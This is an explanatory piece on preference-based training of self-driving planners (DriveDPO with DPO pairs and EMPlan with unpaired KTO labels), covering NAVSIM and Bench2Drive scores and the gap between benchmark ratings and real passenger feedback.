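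Both groups therefore add a rule-based score from NAVSIM, a benchmark made of recorded scenes. The car plans the next four seconds, and a simulator moves it along the plan while everyone else follows the recording. The plan then gets

score = no collision × on the road × (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. "No collision" counts only collisions that are the car's fault. Because the first two terms multiply everything else, a plan that scores 0 on either gets 0 overall.

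In DriveDPO, the policy chooses among 8,192 standard trajectories, which a program derived from human drives. Training has two stages:

1. The policy learns to give each trajectory a probability proportional to similarity^0.1 × rule score, where similarity measures closeness to the recorded human drive. The small exponent makes the rules dominate. A trajectory with ten times the similarity of another gains only 26%.
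2. For each scene, a program samples 1,024 trajectories from the policy and makes one pair. The preferred trajectory has the highest combined score. The rejected one is the trajectory closest to the human drive among those with a rule score below 0.3. Training then makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

The rejected trajectories are thus the deceptive ones, which look human but break a rule. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy without a separate reward model, as PreSa does:

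loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(a⁺) / π_ref(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻) / π_ref(a⁻))])

Here a⁺ is the preferred trajectory, a⁻ the rejected one, π the policy in training and π_ref the policy that the stage started from. At first the two policies are the same, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value in the paper, the loss falls to 0.63 if training doubles the probability of a⁺ and halves that of a⁻.

The first stage reached a NAVSIM score of 88.8, and the second raised it to 90.0. Pairing the best trajectory with the worst, instead of with a deceptive example, gave only 89.3, so the deceptive examples accounted for about half of the second stage's gain. Human drives score 94.8.

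A policy trained on the rules alone scored 87.2. It made more progress than the policy trained on both the rules and human recordings, but caused more collisions. A policy trained on imitation alone scored 82.5, mainly because it left the road more often. The recordings evidently contain information that the rules lack, even though nobody compared any trajectories.

### Good and bad trajectories without pairs

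Chen and colleagues argue that making pairs wastes data, because most of the candidates never enter a pair. Their planner, EMPlan, has only 256 standard trajectories and adjusts each one to the scene. After a first round of training on human drives and rule scores, a program sorts its candidates:

1. It keeps the quarter of the trajectories closest to the human drive.
2. It computes a reward for each from its similarity to the human drive and its rule scores.
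3. It labels those above −0.6 desirable and those below −1.0 undesirable. The rest, which are safe but mediocre, serve as a reference group.

Training then uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Let r be the logarithm of π(a) / π_ref(a), which shows how much more likely a trajectory has become since the first round, and let z be the average of r in the reference group. Then

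loss for a desirable trajectory = weight × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))
loss for an undesirable trajectory = weight × (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

A desirable trajectory should gain more probability than the mediocre ones, and an undesirable one should gain less. Training uses each trajectory individually, so if a scene has ten good candidates and one bad one, all eleven can be used.

The reward in the second step is a sum of logarithms:

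reward = 0.1 · log(similarity) + 0.5 · log(no collision) + 0.5 · log(on the road) + log((5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12)

None of the terms can be above 0, so nothing makes up for a very low safety score. With a no-collision score of 0.01, the reward is at most −2.3, well below the limit for "undesirable". Gains on other terms can still make up for smaller losses of safety. On the road, the planner estimates these scores for each candidate and picks the one with the highest reward. If everything else is perfect, raising progress from 0.8 to 1 makes up for a fall in the estimated no-collision score from 1 to 0.84. Under NAVSIM's own formula, the same gain would only make up for a fall to 0.92, because the safety terms have twice as much influence.

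The second round of training, which combined the unpaired preferences with direct training on the reward, raised EMPlan's score from 88.3 to 89.6. The published comparison has no version that used only the reward in this round, so the contribution of the preferences is unknown. Chen and colleagues report the best score in their comparison, but they leave out DriveDPO, which scored 90.0. The two results also don't isolate the effect of using pairs rather than single labels, because DriveDPO used laser scans as well as cameras, while EMPlan used only cameras and a different image network.

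Both groups acknowledge that their training depends on a simulator that can score trajectories. Shang and colleagues add that the rule-based score, though its output is called a preference, is a fixed weighted formula that can't capture every risk in complex traffic.

### From benchmark scores to passengers

A comfort score of 100 on NAVSIM means little, because nearly every system gets 99.8 or more and human drivers score 99.9. One of these systems is a simple network that receives only the car's own motion and a navigation command, without any view of the road. It often drives off the road, but it passes the comfort check every time.

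The recorded scenes also leave out the reactions of other road users. If the car pulls out too early, the driver behind does not brake or swerve. Shang and colleagues therefore also tested their method on Bench2Drive, where a simulator carries out the car's actions over 220 short routes. Their method completed 30.6% of the routes in time and without a violation, compared with 30.0% for the best older method in the comparison, a difference of about one route.

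Bench2Drive's own comfort score does separate the systems. DriveDPO scored 27, while two older methods scored 44 and 46 but completed only about half as many routes. Ranking these systems by success would therefore give a different order from ranking them by comfort, and nobody asked passengers whether success or comfort mattered more.

Both research groups suggest that their methods could run in real cars, but neither reports a test in one. Shang and colleagues see great potential for safety-critical driving. Chen and colleagues point out that their planner needs only 21 milliseconds per plan, measured on a workstation graphics card.

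Trained raters looking at a screen, rather than passengers, judged the trajectories in Waymo's dataset. They could not feel the braking and did not have to trust the car with their own safety. Van Elburg and colleagues found that a brisk stop caused twice as much discomfort when a pedestrian was ahead, even though the car moved in exactly the same way. A rater who already knows that the pedestrian is safe would probably miss the added discomfort. Because the dataset is a public benchmark, it does not establish that Waymo uses these ratings, or its passengers' ratings, to train the cars in its service.

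None of the five works uses ratings from paying passengers or takeovers by safety drivers, the employees who sit in a test car and can intervene. A company's statement that it "learns from rider feedback" could mean that engineers read complaints and change a weight by hand, or that a program fits a reward model to the ratings. To support the second reading, the company would have to describe how the ratings enter the reward and show that passengers prefer the resulting car.

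Ratings from real rides would also be harder to learn from than comparisons of clips, because a single rating covers the whole ride, and a 15-minute ride at ten steps per second has 9,000 steps. A safety driver's takeover marks a particular moment, but it shows only that the driver expected trouble, and a ride can be unpleasant throughout without giving the driver reason to intervene.
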